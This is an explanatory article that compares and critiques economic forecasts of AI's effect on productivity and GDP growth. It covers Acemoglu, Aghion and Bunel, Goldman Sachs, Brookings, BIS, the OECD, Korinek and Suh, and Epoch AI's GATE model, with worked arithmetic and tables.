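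Aghion and Bunel object to Acemoglu's 23% for adoption because it reflects costs at the time of the study. Using it for a ten-year forecast implies that AI will not get any cheaper. Svanberg and colleagues also calculated how the profitable share would rise as costs fell. From these calculations, Aghion and Bunel get about 50% after ten years if costs fall by 22% a year, which matches the recent decline in computing prices, and about 80% if costs halve every year.

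For the cost saving, Aghion and Bunel include Peng and colleagues' programming trial, which Acemoglu leaves out because its task was too narrow. They also use the customer-support gain after several months, about 25%, rather than the 14% he uses. The three studies then average 40%. Aghion and Bunel treat a gain in output per hour as an equal cut in cost, but a worker who produces 25% more per hour saves 20% of the time. Correcting this lowers the average by only about two points. Leaving out the programming trial would lower it more, and Acemoglu's reason for doing so is sound because little real software work resembles that task.

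Aghion and Bunel call 0.68 points a year their median estimate, but it uses the highest value in their range for the saving and nearly the highest for exposure. Using the midpoints of their three ranges would give 0.43 points a year, still more than six times Acemoglu's figure.

### Which input matters most

The table below shows how each forecast changes when one of its inputs is replaced with the other forecast's value. All results are total TFP gains over ten years.

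| Input swapped | Acemoglu (0.66%) with Aghion and Bunel's value | Aghion and Bunel (6.8%) with Acemoglu's value |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (20% or 60%) | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Adoption (23% or 50%) | 1.4% | 3.1% |
| Labour saving (27% or 40%) | 1.0% | 4.6% |
| Labour's share of cost (53.5% or 57%) | 0.7% | 6.4% |

Exposure matters most in both directions. According to the MIT Stone Center, Aghion and Bunel's figure is 3 times Acemoglu's for exposure, 2.2 times for adoption, 1.5 times for the saving and 1.07 times for labour's share, which multiply to roughly 10. Changing any one of these closes at most about half of the gap in proportional terms.

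Larger savings per task cannot close the gap. If AI did all the labour in Acemoglu's 4.6% of the economy for free, the total gain would still be only 2.5%. The trials and usage logs measure these savings, which have the least room to raise the forecast. Exposure and adoption could raise it more, but estimates of them depend on judgements about what AI could do and what firms will choose to do.

Anthropic's estimate is about sixteen times as large as Acemoglu's, although both imply that AI affects tasks worth 18–20% of all wages. Adhikari (2026), in *AI Economics*, comes to a different conclusion and attributes the gap to the speed-up per task, which is 1.2 to 1.6 times in the trials behind Acemoglu's estimate and 9 to 12 times in the usage data behind Anthropic's.

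This explains only part of the gap. Someone who works ten times as fast saves 90% of the time, which is only 3.3 times Acemoglu's 27%. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from adoption, because Acemoglu cuts the exposed 20% of the economy to 4.6%, while Anthropic assumes widespread use. Anthropic also adds up logarithms, which makes large speed-ups count for more than the time they save.

Higher exposure could explain most of the gap between Penn Wharton's forecast and Acemoglu's. Cunningham lists the Penn Wharton forecast at 0.15 percentage points a year, with 40% of labour income exposed to automation. Replacing the 20% in Acemoglu's formula with that 40%, and changing nothing else, gives a gain of 1.3% over ten years, close to Penn Wharton's 1.5%. However, Penn Wharton models adoption year by year, and its total may not break down in the same way.

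Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026) has a table for investors that includes Penn Wharton's longer-term forecast of a 3% gain by 2055. The second half of that gain takes twenty years to arrive and adds less than 0.1 points a year. The same table lists Aghion and Bunel at 0.2 to 0.4 points a year, well below the 0.68 in their paper, so the table is a poor guide to how the forecasts compare.

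The IMF staff estimate for Europe is a gain of 1% in five years, or 0.2 points a year, which is three times Acemoglu's rate. Comparing yearly rates makes the estimate look higher than it is. If the 1% were the full effect of AI and took ten years to arrive, the rate would be 0.1 points a year. The comparison with Acemoglu depends on whether the gains continue after the fifth year.

### A comparison with electricity and computers

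Aghion and Bunel also estimate AI's effect without the formula by assuming that AI will raise productivity growth by as much as earlier technologies did. In Europe, labour productivity grew by 1.8% a year from 1899 to 1913 and by 3.1% a year from 1921 to 1932, when factories were reorganising around electric power. A similar increase from AI would add 1.3 percentage points to annual growth. In the United States, productivity growth rose from 1.4% a year in 1984–1995 to 2.2% in 1996–2007 as computers and the internet spread, which suggests a gain of 0.8 points.

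These figures are for labour productivity, whereas the formula's 0.68 points are for TFP. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), who work on the OECD's estimates, compare the forecasts in terms of labour productivity and put Aghion and Bunel's at about 1 point a year and Acemoglu's at 0.1. The formula with Aghion and Bunel's inputs therefore gives a result within their historical range of 0.8 to 1.3, while Acemoglu's forecast is far below it.

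Aghion and Bunel's comparison assumes, without showing, that AI is comparable to two of the most important technologies of the twentieth century. It also attributes all of Europe's acceleration between the two periods to electricity, though much else changed. They leave out 1914 to 1920 to avoid the effects of the First World War and reconstruction, but parts of Europe were still rebuilding after 1920.

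The timing of AI's gains is also hard to forecast. Early electric factories kept the layout of water-powered mills, where a single rotating shaft drove all the machines and similar machines had to stand side by side. Owners could rearrange their factories around the flow of work only in the 1910s, when each machine got its own small motor. Aghion and Bunel put the delay at about thirty years. They count from the 1990s, when machine learning (software that learns patterns from data) gained prominence, and expect AI's gains within the next few years. Counting from the chatbots of 2022 would put the gains in the 2050s.

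Acemoglu draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. In his 2026 essay, as Inc. Russia reports, he notes that power stations opened in New York and London in 1881, yet only half of factories and homes used electricity in the 1920s. He thinks AI may spread even more slowly, because companies have to divide work between people and models, retrain staff and decide what to expect from the technology. He assumes that the slow decades of AI adoption are just beginning, while the other reading depends on their having mostly passed, and neither settles which is true.

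Both waves also ended. US labour productivity growth fell to 1% a year in 2008–2017, below its rate before the internet boom. Aghion and Bunel expect the boost from AI to end too, with growth returning to its old rate once firms have finished adopting the technology.

### What the OECD adds

OECD economists start with the same inputs but replace the single multiplication with a model of many industries that trade with each other. *Miracle or Myth* (2024), by Filippucci, Gal and Schief, forecasts 0.25 to 0.6 points a year of extra TFP growth. Rough values for the inputs are 30% of tasks exposed, AI adopted in 20% of those and a 30% cost saving, which multiply to 1.8% over ten years, or 0.18 points a year. With the same cost saving, multiplication alone would give 0.6 points a year if, for example, half of all tasks were exposed and firms adopted AI in 40% of those.

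Links between industries raise the total. Suppose law firms have sales of 100, of which 40 goes to services from other firms and 60 to their own staff, offices and profits. If AI makes the whole operation 10% more efficient, law firms save 10 rather than 6, and their customers pay less for legal work. The right weight in Hulten's theorem is then an industry's sales relative to GDP, which is larger than its own contribution to GDP. But this applies only if AI helps a firm make better use of everything it buys. If AI only saves the lawyers' time, the gain is smaller, and using sales as the weight overstates it.

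Shifts in spending lower the total gain. If an economy has two industries of equal size, and AI makes one 30% more productive and leaves the other unchanged, Hulten's theorem gives a gain of 15%. If customers always want the two products in the same proportions, the real gain is 13%, and the improved industry's share of spending falls from 50% to 43%. Any later improvement there applies to a smaller part of the economy. The reduction is modest in this example and would be tiny for gains as small as Acemoglu's, but it grows quickly when AI helps a few industries a lot and others hardly at all.

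A 2025 study of the G7, the group of seven large rich economies, raised the upper end of the OECD's range for AI's contribution to annual labour productivity growth from 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points. As Conversable Economist quotes it, the top figure requires firms to adopt AI as fast as people adopted mobile phones, and AI to become more capable. Slow adoption would add 0.2 to 0.4 points. G7 labour productivity grew by only 0.6% a year from 2014 to 2023, so even the slow case would raise that rate by at least a third, and the fast case would roughly triple it.

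The 1.3 corresponds to a TFP gain of about 0.9 points a year, or 9% over the decade. To reach that gain with a 30% saving, ignoring links between industries, firms would have to use AI in tasks worth about 29% of the economy, six times Acemoglu's 4.6%. The assumptions about exposure and adoption still account for most of the range, and the more detailed model doesn't produce a high forecast by itself.

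### How well the inputs hold up

Acemoglu's 23% is a weak input because it comes from computer vision, which has different costs from language models. A factory that wants software to spot faulty parts usually needs a system built for its own products, with cameras and thousands of labelled pictures. A chatbot subscription works for many tasks, so a small saving on each can cover the cost. This suggests that AI would save money in well over 23% of the exposed tasks.

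But firms do not always use a tool that would be profitable. In Microsoft's trial, use of the same assistant varied widely between firms that all had licences for it, so price did little to limit use there. Acemoglu's 2026 essay also bases its adoption figure on how slowly organisations change. It uses the spread of electricity and computers to conclude that firms will automate a quarter of the exposed 20% within ten years, or 5% of all work. The figure has hardly changed, but the pace of organisational change is a better basis for forecasting the adoption of language models than the cost of computer vision, which he used before.

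The exposure figure dates from 2023 and stays fixed throughout the forecast. AI systems can now do tasks that the 2023 raters thought were out of reach, and each one increases the share of the economy that AI could affect. Acemoglu acknowledges in the essay that models have improved faster than he and other experts expected. He keeps his forecast because he thinks few applications are both easy to install and able to change how firms produce things.

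His example is speech recognition, which he has used since 1997 because of trouble with his hands. One version of the program had a claimed accuracy of 99%, but the remaining errors can change the meaning of a sentence, so he has to reread every email. The lesson applies to tasks in which a person must check everything, and less to tasks such as coding, where software can often detect mistakes automatically.

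The exposure ratings and the labour saving in Acemoglu's formula also reflect different levels of AI ability. Eloundou and colleagues' broad measure counts a task as exposed if AI, with suitable software, could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. Acemoglu uses ratings from that study but assumes an average saving of 27%. If AI did save half the labour in the tasks that firms automate, his formula would give 1.2% instead of 0.66%. He has a good reason to use 27%, which comes from trials, while the ratings are judgements about what should be possible.

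Other assumptions could make even 0.66% too high. The formula assumes that people spend every hour AI saves on equally valuable work. The GitHub data suggest otherwise, since most of the gain in writing code never reached finished software. Aghion and Bunel also worry about competition, because a few large companies already control much of the data and computing power behind AI, and similar companies discouraged new firms from entering digital markets after the 1990s. If AI suppliers can charge high prices, firms will find AI worth using in fewer tasks. Such pricing power would also violate the assumption of competitive markets in Hulten's theorem.

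### New products, research and harmful tasks

The formula counts cheaper ways of doing today's tasks, but AI could affect output in other ways. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, begins with the four channels Acemoglu distinguishes: AI can take over tasks from people, make people more productive in tasks they still do, improve machines in tasks that are already automated, and create new tasks and products. His 0.66% covers the first two channels. He expects little from better machines in automated tasks because earlier software has made many of those tasks cheap.

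The formula's omission of new products is harder to dismiss. An economist who applied it to electricity in 1890 would have counted savings on lamp oil and steam engines but missed radio, refrigerators and the industries that grew around them. Aghion and Bunel's historical comparison includes new products, as far as the productivity statistics recorded them, which may be one reason it gives much higher figures than Acemoglu's inputs do.

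Both papers also leave out the gains from AI speeding up research. Aghion and Bunel say their estimate may be a lower bound for this reason, but decline to put a number on the effect. An AI system can propose millions of new materials, but laboratories still have to make and test them, and nobody knows how long the gains would take to reach production.

Acemoglu replies that some new tasks will do more harm than good. His main example is designing algorithms that manipulate people online. A company may pay engineers and buy computing power to keep users scrolling longer than they would choose, and advertisers may pay for the extra attention. GDP counts this spending as output even if the users are worse off. If competing firms then spend more on manipulation, GDP can rise again without anyone gaining. Adding an estimate for new tasks to the 0.66% would count harmful products alongside useful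 ones.

The argument strongly supports a warning that higher GDP does not always make people better off, but it gives much less support to a low GDP forecast. A harmful service that people or firms pay for still adds to measured output, so leaving out new tasks makes the forecast too low whether or not those tasks benefit anyone.

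## Goldman Sachs's 7% and the Brookings case for nearly doubling output

Two estimates from spring 2023, a year before Acemoglu's first draft, put AI's effect on growth far above his 0.07 percentage points a year. Economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could add about 1.5 points a year to US labour productivity growth and eventually raise world GDP by 7%. Three economists writing for the Brookings Institution described a scenario in which output nearly doubles in twenty years. Later forecasters have used both estimates as inputs.

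### How Goldman Sachs scored occupations

Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues published the bank's estimate in March 2023 as *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*. They started from O*NET, which describes more than 900 US occupations using 39 broad work activities. After reviewing the literature on what generative AI might do, they marked 13 of the activities as exposed, including getting information, analysing data and administrative work.

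O*NET also rates the difficulty of each activity in each occupation from 1 to 7, and Hatzius and colleagues assumed that AI could do activities up to level 4. In data analysis, working out the interest cost of a new building is level 4, and analysing the cost of medical care in all US hospitals is level 6. They treated jobs with a lot of outdoor or physical work as impossible to automate.

Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could do 25% of US work. The share was 46% in office administration and 44% in law, but only 6% in construction. Worldwide it was 18%, because poorer countries have fewer office jobs.

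Hatzius and colleagues then sorted jobs by the share of their work that AI could do. They assumed that AI would replace workers in jobs with a share of at least 50%, assist those in jobs with 10% to 49%, and not affect the rest. This put 7% of US workers in the replaced group, 63% in the assisted group and 30% in the unaffected group. The cut-offs, which they acknowledge are illustrative, treat a job at 49% very differently from one at 51%.

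### From exposed jobs to 1.5 points a year

The estimated gain for assisted workers comes from five studies of firms that adopted earlier kinds of AI. Productivity per worker at these firms grew 1.7 to 6.8 percentage points a year faster, with a median of 2.6. The task scores therefore seem to matter mainly for sorting jobs into groups. The studies date from 2019 to 2022, before chatbots, and firms that adopt a technology early may have been improving faster anyway.

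The estimate also includes gains from replaced workers who find new jobs. If a firm replaces 7 of its 100 workers and produces as much as before, its output per hour rises by about 7.5%, but GDP rises only when those seven find other work. Hatzius and colleagues assumed that most replaced workers would, in jobs only slightly less productive than their old ones.

Their evidence for this is mixed. They cite a study by the economist David Autor and colleagues, which found that 60% of today's workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. But they also cite a study by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which found that since the 1980s technology has displaced workers faster than it has created new work for them. Together, the studies support re-employment over several decades better than within ten years.

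| Assumption changed | Extra US labour productivity growth, points a year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 1.5 |
| AI manages tasks only up to level 2 | 0.3 |
| AI manages tasks up to level 6 | 2.9 |
| AI replaces nobody | 1.2 |
| AI replaces many more workers | 2.4 |
| Gains take 20 years instead of 10 | 0.7 |
| Gains take 30 years | 0.5 |

Most of the baseline gain comes from workers assisted by AI, since the gain is still 1.2 points when AI replaces nobody. The calculation is very sensitive to the 50% rule. Much more powerful AI raises the exposed share of work only from 25% to 27% but almost doubles the productivity gain, probably because more jobs pass the 50% threshold and count as replaced. AI systems in 2026 can do a good deal of analysis that Hatzius and colleagues placed above level 4. This supports the higher estimates, although businesses may not adopt AI for all the work it can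 do.

The 1.5 points apply to a ten-year period that starts when about half of businesses have adopted generative AI. Applying them to 2023–2033 puts the gain too early by however many years adoption takes to reach that level.

To extend their US estimate to the world, Hatzius and colleagues adjusted for each country's mix of industries and got an average gain of 1.4 percentage points a year for ten years. That compounds to about 15%, but their headline figure for world GDP is a gain of 7%, or almost $7 trillion. They expected poorer countries to gain later, which may account for part of the difference, but they did not reconcile the two numbers. They considered the estimate too uncertain to include in the bank's own economic forecasts, so the 7% was originally a scenario rather than a forecast.

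### What Goldman Sachs has said since

In October 2023 the bank added AI to its forecasts, but at a much lower rate. AI would add 0.1 percentage points to US growth in 2027 and 0.4 points by 2034, according to the Taiwanese financial news site Anue鉅亨 (*高盛上調美國與全球長期GDP預測 因生成式AI提振生產力*). If the contribution rises steadily between those years, US GDP would be about 2% higher in 2034. Acemoglu estimates a GDP gain of roughly 1% over ten years, or about 1.5% if AI sets off a large investment boom.

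The gap between the two forecasts is wider than these totals suggest, because Goldman's contribution is still rising in 2034 and covers only what AI adds to the growth the bank already expected. In Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani keep the baseline of 1.5 points a year after wide adoption and say such gains could, at face value, raise world GDP by as much as 15%. They then reduce the effect on growth because their forecasts already assumed continued technical progress. Investment in computers and communications has been the main driver of productivity growth in major economies for 20 to 30 years, so some of AI's contribution replaces an older source of growth. They add that TFP growth usually slows as countries develop.

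In early 2026 Jan Hatzius, the bank's chief economist, said that AI investment had "basically zero" effect on US growth in 2025. TechRadar's *Top Goldman Sachs economist says AI barely had any effect* reports that imported parts make up roughly 75% of the cost of a data centre, and GDP calculations subtract imports. His remark does not contradict the 1.5-point estimate, which concerns what people produce with AI once most firms use it.

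### How output nearly doubles in "Machines of Mind"

Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023), in *Machines of mind*, start with Hulten's theorem. If AI makes cognitive workers (people who work with words, numbers and ideas) 30% more productive, and their work makes up 60% of the economy, total productivity rises by 30% × 60%, or 18%. The 30% is a round number for illustration. The studies they cite found gains ranging from 14% for call-centre staff to a doubling of speed on writing and programming tasks.

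The essay's gain per task is close to Acemoglu's 27%. The two estimates differ mostly in the share of the economy that AI affects, which is 60% in the essay and 4.6% in his paper. The share is larger because the essay applies the gain to all cognitive work and doesn't deduct tasks that AI can't do or firms that don't use it. The larger share alone makes the essay's result 13 times as large. Most of the remaining difference comes from Acemoglu's adjustment for labour's share of costs, which the essay does not make.

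The yearly rate depends on how long the gain takes. Axios' *What AI means for growth, incomes and inflation* (2023) converts the 18% into 1.7 extra points a year over ten years. The essay's text gives "a decade or two" for the same gain, which would be 0.8 points a year over twenty years.

The near-doubling also needs faster innovation. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek argue that scientists, engineers and managers do cognitive work too, so AI should speed up the discovery and spread of new methods. They add one percentage point a year for this to a baseline of 1.5%, CBO's projection of productivity growth at the time. Over twenty years the arithmetic is:

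1.025²⁰ × 1.18 = 1.64 × 1.18 ≈ 1.93

| Path | Output after 20 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|
| 1.5% growth a year, no AI | 1.35 |
| The same, plus the 18% gain | 1.59 |
| Plus 0.45 extra points a year | 1.74 |
| Plus one extra point a year instead | 1.93 |

Without AI, output would still rise by about a third over twenty years (the essay gives 33%, and compounding 1.5% annual growth gives 35%). Compared with that path, AI raises output by about 44%, which is large but much less than the near doubling suggests.

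The extra point is an assumption, and the essay's worked example supports a smaller increase. In the example, productivity grows by 2% a year, the cognitive workers behind that growth become 20% more productive, and growth rises by a fifth, to 2.4%. Applying the same rule to the essay's 30% gain and 1.5% baseline adds 0.45 points, as in the third row of the table. To add a full point, these workers would have to become 67% more productive. The rule also assumes that growth stays higher permanently, which would not happen if new ideas become harder to find.

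Some of the gain might never appear in GDP. Statisticians sometimes measure the output of knowledge work by the labour that goes into it, so if an analyst writes a better report in the same time, measured output does not change. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek call such unmeasured gains "silent productivity growth".

### What McKinsey's trillions count

The consulting firm McKinsey published a third widely quoted figure in June 2023. It estimated that generative AI could add "the equivalent of" $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year across 63 use cases, or applications of AI to particular business problems, such as drafting replies to customers (quoted in Thompson, 2023). The total adds up what these applications would be worth to the companies that used them, in lower costs and higher sales.

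McKinsey compared this total with the United Kingdom's 2021 GDP of $3.1 trillion, but the total is not a GDP forecast, because a company's gain can differ from the economy's. If an insurer saves $1 million on claims staff, GDP rises only when those people produce something elsewhere. If a shop uses AI to write better advertisements, some of its new sales may come from a competitor. The total also describes a level of use that companies might reach at some unspecified date.

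Goldman's $7 trillion and 7% imply a world GDP of about $100 trillion, so McKinsey's total is worth roughly 2.6% to 4.4% of world GDP. If companies took ten years to achieve the full amount and all of it counted as output, annual growth would be 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher. Cunningham lists McKinsey's growth estimate as 0.1 to 0.6 points, but World Commerce Review's *Should AI stay or should AI go?* cites McKinsey among analysts who expect 1 to 1.5 points.

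### How the BIS model turned 1.5 points into 30%

The clearest example of one estimate being used as an input to another is the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) model in *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation* (Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues, 2024). The model includes many industries that buy from each other, along with households, a government and a central bank. The paper rates each industry's exposure by linking ten AI applications to 52 abilities that jobs require. It assumes a total productivity gain of 1.5 points a year for ten years and uses the ratings only to divide that gain between industries. In the model, GDP after those ten years is almost 30% higher than without AI.

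*Artificial intelligence, labour markets and inflation* (Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) gets from 1.5 points a year to 30% more output partly by treating labour productivity growth as TFP growth. It cites Goldman Sachs and *Machines of Mind* for a range of 0.5 to 1.5 points of labour productivity growth, which already includes the extra investment that AI brings. Its model applies the 1.5 points to TFP and then adds the investment again. Ten years of 1.5 points raises TFP by 16%, and the usual multiplier turns that into about 25% more output. Links between industries may account for the rest. If the model had treated the 1.5 points as labour productivity growth, GDP would have been only about 16% higher, with hours worked unchanged.

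Aldasoro and colleagues studied how AI would affect inflation and different industries, and an assumed total is a reasonable starting point for that. But their 30% is not independent evidence of AI's effect on growth. Cunningham's list of forecasts includes the BIS model, at 2.5 points a year, alongside the Goldman estimate of 1.5 points that it relies on. In a 2026 bulletin, BIS economists put the median estimate across studies at about 0.5 points of TFP growth a year, a third of Goldman's estimate. With that input, the model's 30% would shrink to roughly 9%.

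Other authors also report different figures for *Machines of Mind*. Cunningham lists it at 2.8 points a year, adding the extra point to an 18% gain spread over ten years. World Commerce Review includes it in a range of 1 to 1.5 points, and Apollo Academy gives 0.5 points at the peak. *Machines of Mind* cites Goldman's 7% and calls it reasonable, so the two are not fully independent sources.

### Electricity, computers and the next ten years

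Hatzius and colleagues support their estimate with two earlier technologies, the electric motor (which they date to about 1890) and the personal computer (1981). They find that in both cases a productivity boom began about 20 years after the invention, when roughly half of US businesses had adopted it. Labour productivity then grew about 1.5 percentage points a year faster for ten years.

This matches their calculated figure exactly, but it is weak confirmation. Their scenarios range from 0.3 to about 3 points, so the exact match is partly luck. The comparison rests on only two cases, both of which were followed by a boom. The estimated size of a past boom also depends on the years chosen. Aghion and Bunel, for example, put the computer boom at 0.8 points.

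The timing is even less certain. A twenty-year lag from the first chatbots would put the effects in 2042, but Goldman Sachs expects measurable effects from 2027. Hatzius and colleagues argue that AI should spread faster because people can use it in ordinary language, much as graphical screens opened computers to people who could not type commands. *Machines of Mind* adds that the internet already reaches most workplaces, so firms do not have to build a new network first. Both arguments explain why people start using AI quickly, but they apply less well to reorganising work, which took most of the time with electricity.

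AI investment has already grown much faster than Hatzius and colleagues expected. In 2023 they thought US investment in AI could approach 1% of GDP by 2030. The bank's outlook for 2027, as reported in Business Today's *Global economy to grow 2.8% in 2027*, projects that US spending on AI hardware will rise by more than $500 billion in a single year, or over 1.5% of GDP. In the same outlook, the bank still describes the productivity gains as relatively limited, but expects larger ones once firms reorganise and more industries adopt AI.

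The history of computers is also evidence against the permanent extra percentage point of growth in *Machines of Mind*. By the essay's own account, the computer boom lasted only about ten years, which fits a one-time gain better than a lasting rise in the growth rate.

Martin Baily, one of the essay's three authors, has since studied this question with economists at Brookings and the Federal Reserve. Their paper, summarised in Brookings' *Generative AI at the crossroads*, compares AI with the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope. The light bulb raised output once, and its effect on growth faded when everyone had one. The dynamo led to a long series of inventions, and the microscope made research itself more productive. In the latest version, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) find "suggestive evidence" that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope, and expect it to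 raise productivity growth.

They also warn that revolutionary technologies have historically taken a long time to spread through the economy. In the first version, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) raise the same problem that led Goldman Sachs to lower its forecast, which is that the current trend includes fading gains from earlier information technology. Suppose productivity grows by 1.5% a year and 0.5 points of this come from older software and computers. If that half point disappears while AI adds 1.5 points, growth rises to 2.5%, not 3%.

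## Models of full automation by Korinek and Suh and by Epoch AI

In the forecasts so far, people still do most of the work. Korinek and Suh's forecast of 18% annual growth and Epoch AI's of 30% come from models in which machines eventually do every task, so the economy can keep adding machines without needing more people to run them.

### Growth by adding machines

Once machines can do every task, yearly growth equals the share of output that people save and invest, times the yearly output from a dollar's worth of machines, minus the yearly rate of wear. With ordinary textbook values of 20% for saving, 33 cents for output per dollar of machines and 5% for wear, growth is only 1.7% a year. With 30% saved and 50 cents of output per dollar of machines, growth is 0.30 × 0.50 − 0.05, or 10%.

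The economy can keep up either rate with no new technology and no extra workers, because the yield stays the same however many machines there are. As long as production needs people, each extra dollar of machines yields a little less. In the first example, once the yield has fallen to 25 cents, investment only replaces worn-out machines, and growth stops unless technology improves.

The yield of capital after full automation depends more on the cost of a machine that can do a person's job than on the yield of today's capital, much of which is houses, roads and other things that cannot replace a worker. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and does work worth $50,000 a year, a yield of 50 cents per dollar. If its price falls to $50,000, the yield doubles to a dollar, and growth in the second example rises from 10% to 25%. Growth is lower if machines lose value faster, and AI chips go out of date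 within a few years. If machines lost 15% of their value a year instead of 5%, the 10% growth would fall to zero.

In their survey of the theory, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), Trammell and Korinek expect the yield to rise after full automation. While a shortage of workers holds back output, companies profit most from inventions that make workers more productive. Once machines can do all the work, companies gain more by improving the machines. If the yield started at 50 cents and rose by 3% a year, growth would go from 10% to about 15% in ten years and keep accelerating.

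Trammell and Korinek also argue that full automation would come even if robots never improved, because rising wages would eventually make a machine that could do any job cheaper than a person. But if such a machine cost $1 million a year to run, and a worker earned $60,000 with annual raises of 2%, the machine would become cheaper only after about 140 years. Any forecast of full automation within a few decades therefore depends on much cheaper or more capable machines.

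### How Korinek and Suh get 18%

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task humans can. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing power a machine needs for each. For example, they split teaching economics, a single task in O*NET, into many small ones, such as recalling a theory, preparing slides and reading students' faces. They argue that new jobs only recombine these small tasks, so their model has no separate source of the new human work that economists usually expect to replace some of the work machines take over.

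An automation frontier moves up the ranking of tasks at a steady exponential rate, much as computer chips have improved. Machines can do every task below the frontier and none above it. The results depend on how the tasks are spread along the ranking. In a business-as-usual scenario, there is no hardest task, 1% of the remaining human tasks become automated each year, and output grows by about 2% a year, as in the past.

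The two AGI scenarios have a hardest task, because the human brain has limited computing capacity. The frontier passes that task after 20 years in one scenario and after 5 in the other. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek explains that these timelines match the range given by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. They reflect one expert's opinion from 2023, not a calculation by Korinek and Suh.

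In the 20-year scenario, growth settles at 18% a year, which doubles output about every four years. The five-year scenario has the same formula for long-run growth, but growth takes off sooner. The table compares Korinek and Suh's inputs with the two earlier examples and with a case in which people save less.

| Case | Share of output saved | Yearly output per dollar of machines | Yearly wear | Growth a year |
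|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary textbook values | 20% | $0.33 | 5% | 1.7% |
| More saving, better machines | 30% | $0.50 | 5% | 10% |
| Korinek and Suh | 56% | $0.50 | 10% | 18% |
| Korinek and Suh, with less saving | 25% | $0.50 | 10% | 2.5% |

Households in the model choose to save 56% of their income because machines earn their owners 40% a year after depreciation. If they saved a quarter, roughly what the world saves now, growth would be 2.5%. The 18% growth rate therefore depends as much on how people respond to very high returns as on what machines can do.

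Trammell and Korinek find arguments for both higher and lower saving. Today, people who live mostly off investments save more than people who live off wages, so saving could rise as income shifts to the owners of machines. It could also fall if retirees own most of the machines and spend the returns. But if machines keep improving, growth still accelerates in a standard model of saving, because people would not cut their saving fast enough to prevent it.

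The 18% also describes a different period from most of the other forecasts. Cunningham lists it with estimates for roughly the next ten years, but it is the long-run growth rate in a scenario where machines need 20 years to take over all work.

### Why wages collapse in the model

Wages collapse in both AGI scenarios before machines can do every task. At the start, machines do 61% of the small tasks. As they take over more, workers are concentrated in fewer tasks and machines are spread across more. Eventually there is as much labour on each human task as machinery on each automated one, and an employer has no reason to pay a person more than it costs to use a machine. With Korinek and Suh's starting stock of machines, wages collapse when machines can do 82% of tasks. Adding machines delays the collapse, but in the five-year scenario it still comes after about three years.

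The wage then stays flat while output doubles every four years. Korinek and Suh's starting values imply a final wage about 64% below the initial one. Cunningham gives a fall of 85%, but that figure comes from a separate example in the paper, in which capital is fixed and ten times as plentiful as labour.

Trammell and Korinek treat the effect on wages as much less certain than the effect on growth. If machines can replace people in most work but only imperfectly, wages rise quickly because people become scarce relative to the machines they work with. Data on today's economy cannot settle the question because they fit versions of the model with very different final wages. In another scenario from Korinek and Suh's paper, machines take over many tasks quickly but a long tail of hard ones remains. Wages also collapse in this scenario, then start to recover around the ninth year, once the economy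 has built enough machines to make labour scarce again.

### The three parts of GATE

Korinek and Suh set the speed of automation in advance. In Epoch AI's model, GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), the speed depends on how much the world invests in AI. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes three linked parts of the model.

1. AI development. The world spends money on chips, chip factories and data centres, and on research into better hardware and software. This builds up "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently AI software uses it. Research brings diminishing returns, and building faster costs more.
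2. Automation. Some of the compute trains AI models and the rest runs them. More compute for training lets AI do a larger share of tasks. More compute for running the models supplies more "digital workers" and can also extend the range of tasks.
3. The wider economy. Digital workers, people, ordinary capital and natural resources produce output. The world consumes part of it and invests the rest, some of it in AI.

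The investment increases automation and output, and part of that output pays for further investment. Epoch AI calls this the automation feedback loop.

In Epoch AI's model, a single imaginary planner chooses each year's investment to maximize a typical household's lifetime benefit from consumption. Epoch AI's researchers used a planner to avoid guessing how competitive AI markets will be. Under the default settings, the planner knows in advance how much automation each amount of compute will bring. Real investors don't know this, and they also have to worry that competitors will copy their inventions.

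The planner therefore invests enormous sums at once. Potlogea and Ho's *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output, while Epoch AI's launch post, *GATE* (2025), puts it at nearly $20 trillion, or 20%. Potlogea and Ho note that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year. AI that could do all work would earn much of that, so bringing full automation forward by even one year could be worth trillions of dollars.

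With the default settings, the model gives world growth of 23% in 2027 and 30% by 2035. The hosts of *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about GATE, found the 23% hard to believe, and Potlogea and Ho themselves consider it extremely unlikely. This growth depends on the world spending about $25 trillion on AI in 2025. The world spent far less, so the growth will not arrive on the model's schedule.

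Ege Erdil, the lead author, does not expect the United States to grow by 30% a year over the next ten years either. In a statement that Cunningham quotes, he says the figure follows from "some reasonable parameter values" but acknowledges that the model may be wrong.

### Growth before full automation

Two figures for growth under partial automation seem to conflict because they come from different versions of the model. In the default run, growth is more than 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks and passes 30% once AI can do about 50% to 70%. In another version, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks.

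The 12% is from a run in which Potlogea and Ho switched on three optional obstacles. In that run, AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, so they invest less. Investors think there is a 50% chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks. Workers whose tasks AI takes over cannot move to other tasks. Even with all three, growth becomes explosive around the point of full automation.

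Growth above 20% looks surprising when people still do 70% of tasks, especially since GATE's default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, so the human tasks limit the gains from automating the rest. A simplified calculation with this elasticity helps explain the growth. If AI did 30% of tasks in unlimited amounts and everyone moved to the other 70%, the total contribution of human and digital labour would rise to about 2.5 times its old level, or about 25% a year over four years. If displaced workers could not move, it would rise to only about 1.7 times its old level.

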